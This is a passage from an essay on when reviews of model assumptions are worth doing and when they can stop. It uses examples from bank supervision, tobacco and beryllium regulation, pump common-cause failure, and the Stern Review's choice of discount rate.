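A decision may be needed before a review can be finished. Menzies and colleagues acknowledge that when modellers have to produce results quickly, they have less opportunity to test the model, and stakeholders have less time to raise questions. They recommend starting earlier. Mielke and colleagues add that too much rigour can do harm if it prevents a timely decision.

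A review is worth doing if

(chance that it changes the decision) × (average benefit when it does) > cost of the review and the delay

A £30,000 review with a 5% chance of preventing a £2 million mistake has an expected benefit of £100,000. By the same reasoning, a model that nobody uses for a decision needs no review. Di Francesco and colleagues point out that even an unreliable model poses no risk beyond its development cost if its results remain unused. They also cite the British principle that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk. This can go wrong when the risk estimate comes from the model under review, because a model that greatly underestimates the risk will then receive little scrutiny. The ICH guideline partly avoids this by having companies rate the consequences of a wrong decision separately from the model.

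Reviews can also turn into form-filling. An engineer could complete every line of the pump record with "expert judgement" and "review annually" without making anyone safer. Two US bank regulators recently acted on a similar complaint. Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, reports that they adopted standards in August directing examiners to focus on material financial risks. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes this as a move away from concerns about process and documentation.

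Waiting for a loss to become visible may save examiners useless paperwork, but they will then find the assumption behind it too late. A poorly documented assumption can be the first sign of a material risk. A better way to prevent form-filling is to count how often reviews change a model or a decision. If fifty reviews in a row change nothing, either the models are sound or the reviewers are only filling in forms, and an outsider could check a few of the reviews to find out which.

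The most serious objection to reviewing assumptions is that people can use review to block a decision they dislike. Every model has assumptions, so an opponent can always ask for one more study. Saltelli and colleagues cite histories of how tobacco companies exaggerated the uncertainty about the harm from smoking, and how industry did the same to resist stricter limits on exposure to beryllium, a toxic metal. When the White House budget office proposed new standards for government risk assessments in 2006, a critic saw them as an attempt to "bog the process down, in the name of transparency".

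One defence is to ask the same things of critics as of modellers. A critic should name a specific alternative, give some reason to believe it, and explain how it would change the decision. The British farm workers could have passed this test, because they could say which conditions of safe use failed and why that would increase their exposure. A company that says only "more research is needed" would fail it. The people in charge should also treat delay as a choice with its own harmful consequences. Mielke and colleagues observe that not deciding for lack of information is itself a passive decision.

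### When a review can stop

Reviewers can never check every assumption, since every reason for believing one depends on others. The usual answer is that they can stop when no plausible alternative would change the decision. Saltelli and colleagues quote a similar test from the economist Edward Leamer, who considers a conclusion sturdy only if the range of assumptions tested is wide enough to be credible and the range of results is still narrow enough to be useful.

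Sometimes this rule even covers causes that nobody has thought of. Suppose the regulator would accept a 0.01 probability of losing both pumps on a demand. If each pump fails with probability 0.01, the probability of losing both can't be higher than that, even if every failure has a shared cause. The engineer could stop looking for shared causes because finding one wouldn't change the decision, though she would still need to trust the failure rate. The actual limit is 0.0002, so a shared cause she hasn't found could still change the decision, and she must keep looking.

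The rule fails when reviewers can't recognise the alternative that matters. Modellers who think of rock as uniform will not consider seepage of 3 metres a year plausible. The rule can also fail if reviewers test alternatives only one at a time, as with the drain and the door. A decision may look settled because the list of options is too short. Analysts could have tried every plausible value in a model of flood walls in Pickering without discovering that water could be held back upstream. Inviting people with different knowledge can reduce these problems, but the reviewers still have to decide whom to invite and when to stop.

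The rule also gives no answer when the plausible alternatives come from different values. The Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change, gave future harm a lot of weight by discounting it at about 1.4% a year. Critics such as the economist William Nordhaus preferred rates closer to what investors earn. Preventing £1,000 of damage a century from now is worth about £249 today at 1.4%, but less than £8 at 5%. Spending £50 to prevent that damage is therefore worthwhile at the lower rate but not at the higher one.

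Saltelli and colleagues criticise both sides for taking such uncertain numbers at face value in calculations covering two centuries, and for not testing all their assumptions together. Doing so would have shown how much of the disagreement came from the discount rate. But the choice of rate depends partly on how much people today owe future generations, and running the model more can't settle that. The analysts can report the result at each rate, but the government has to choose one and defend it.
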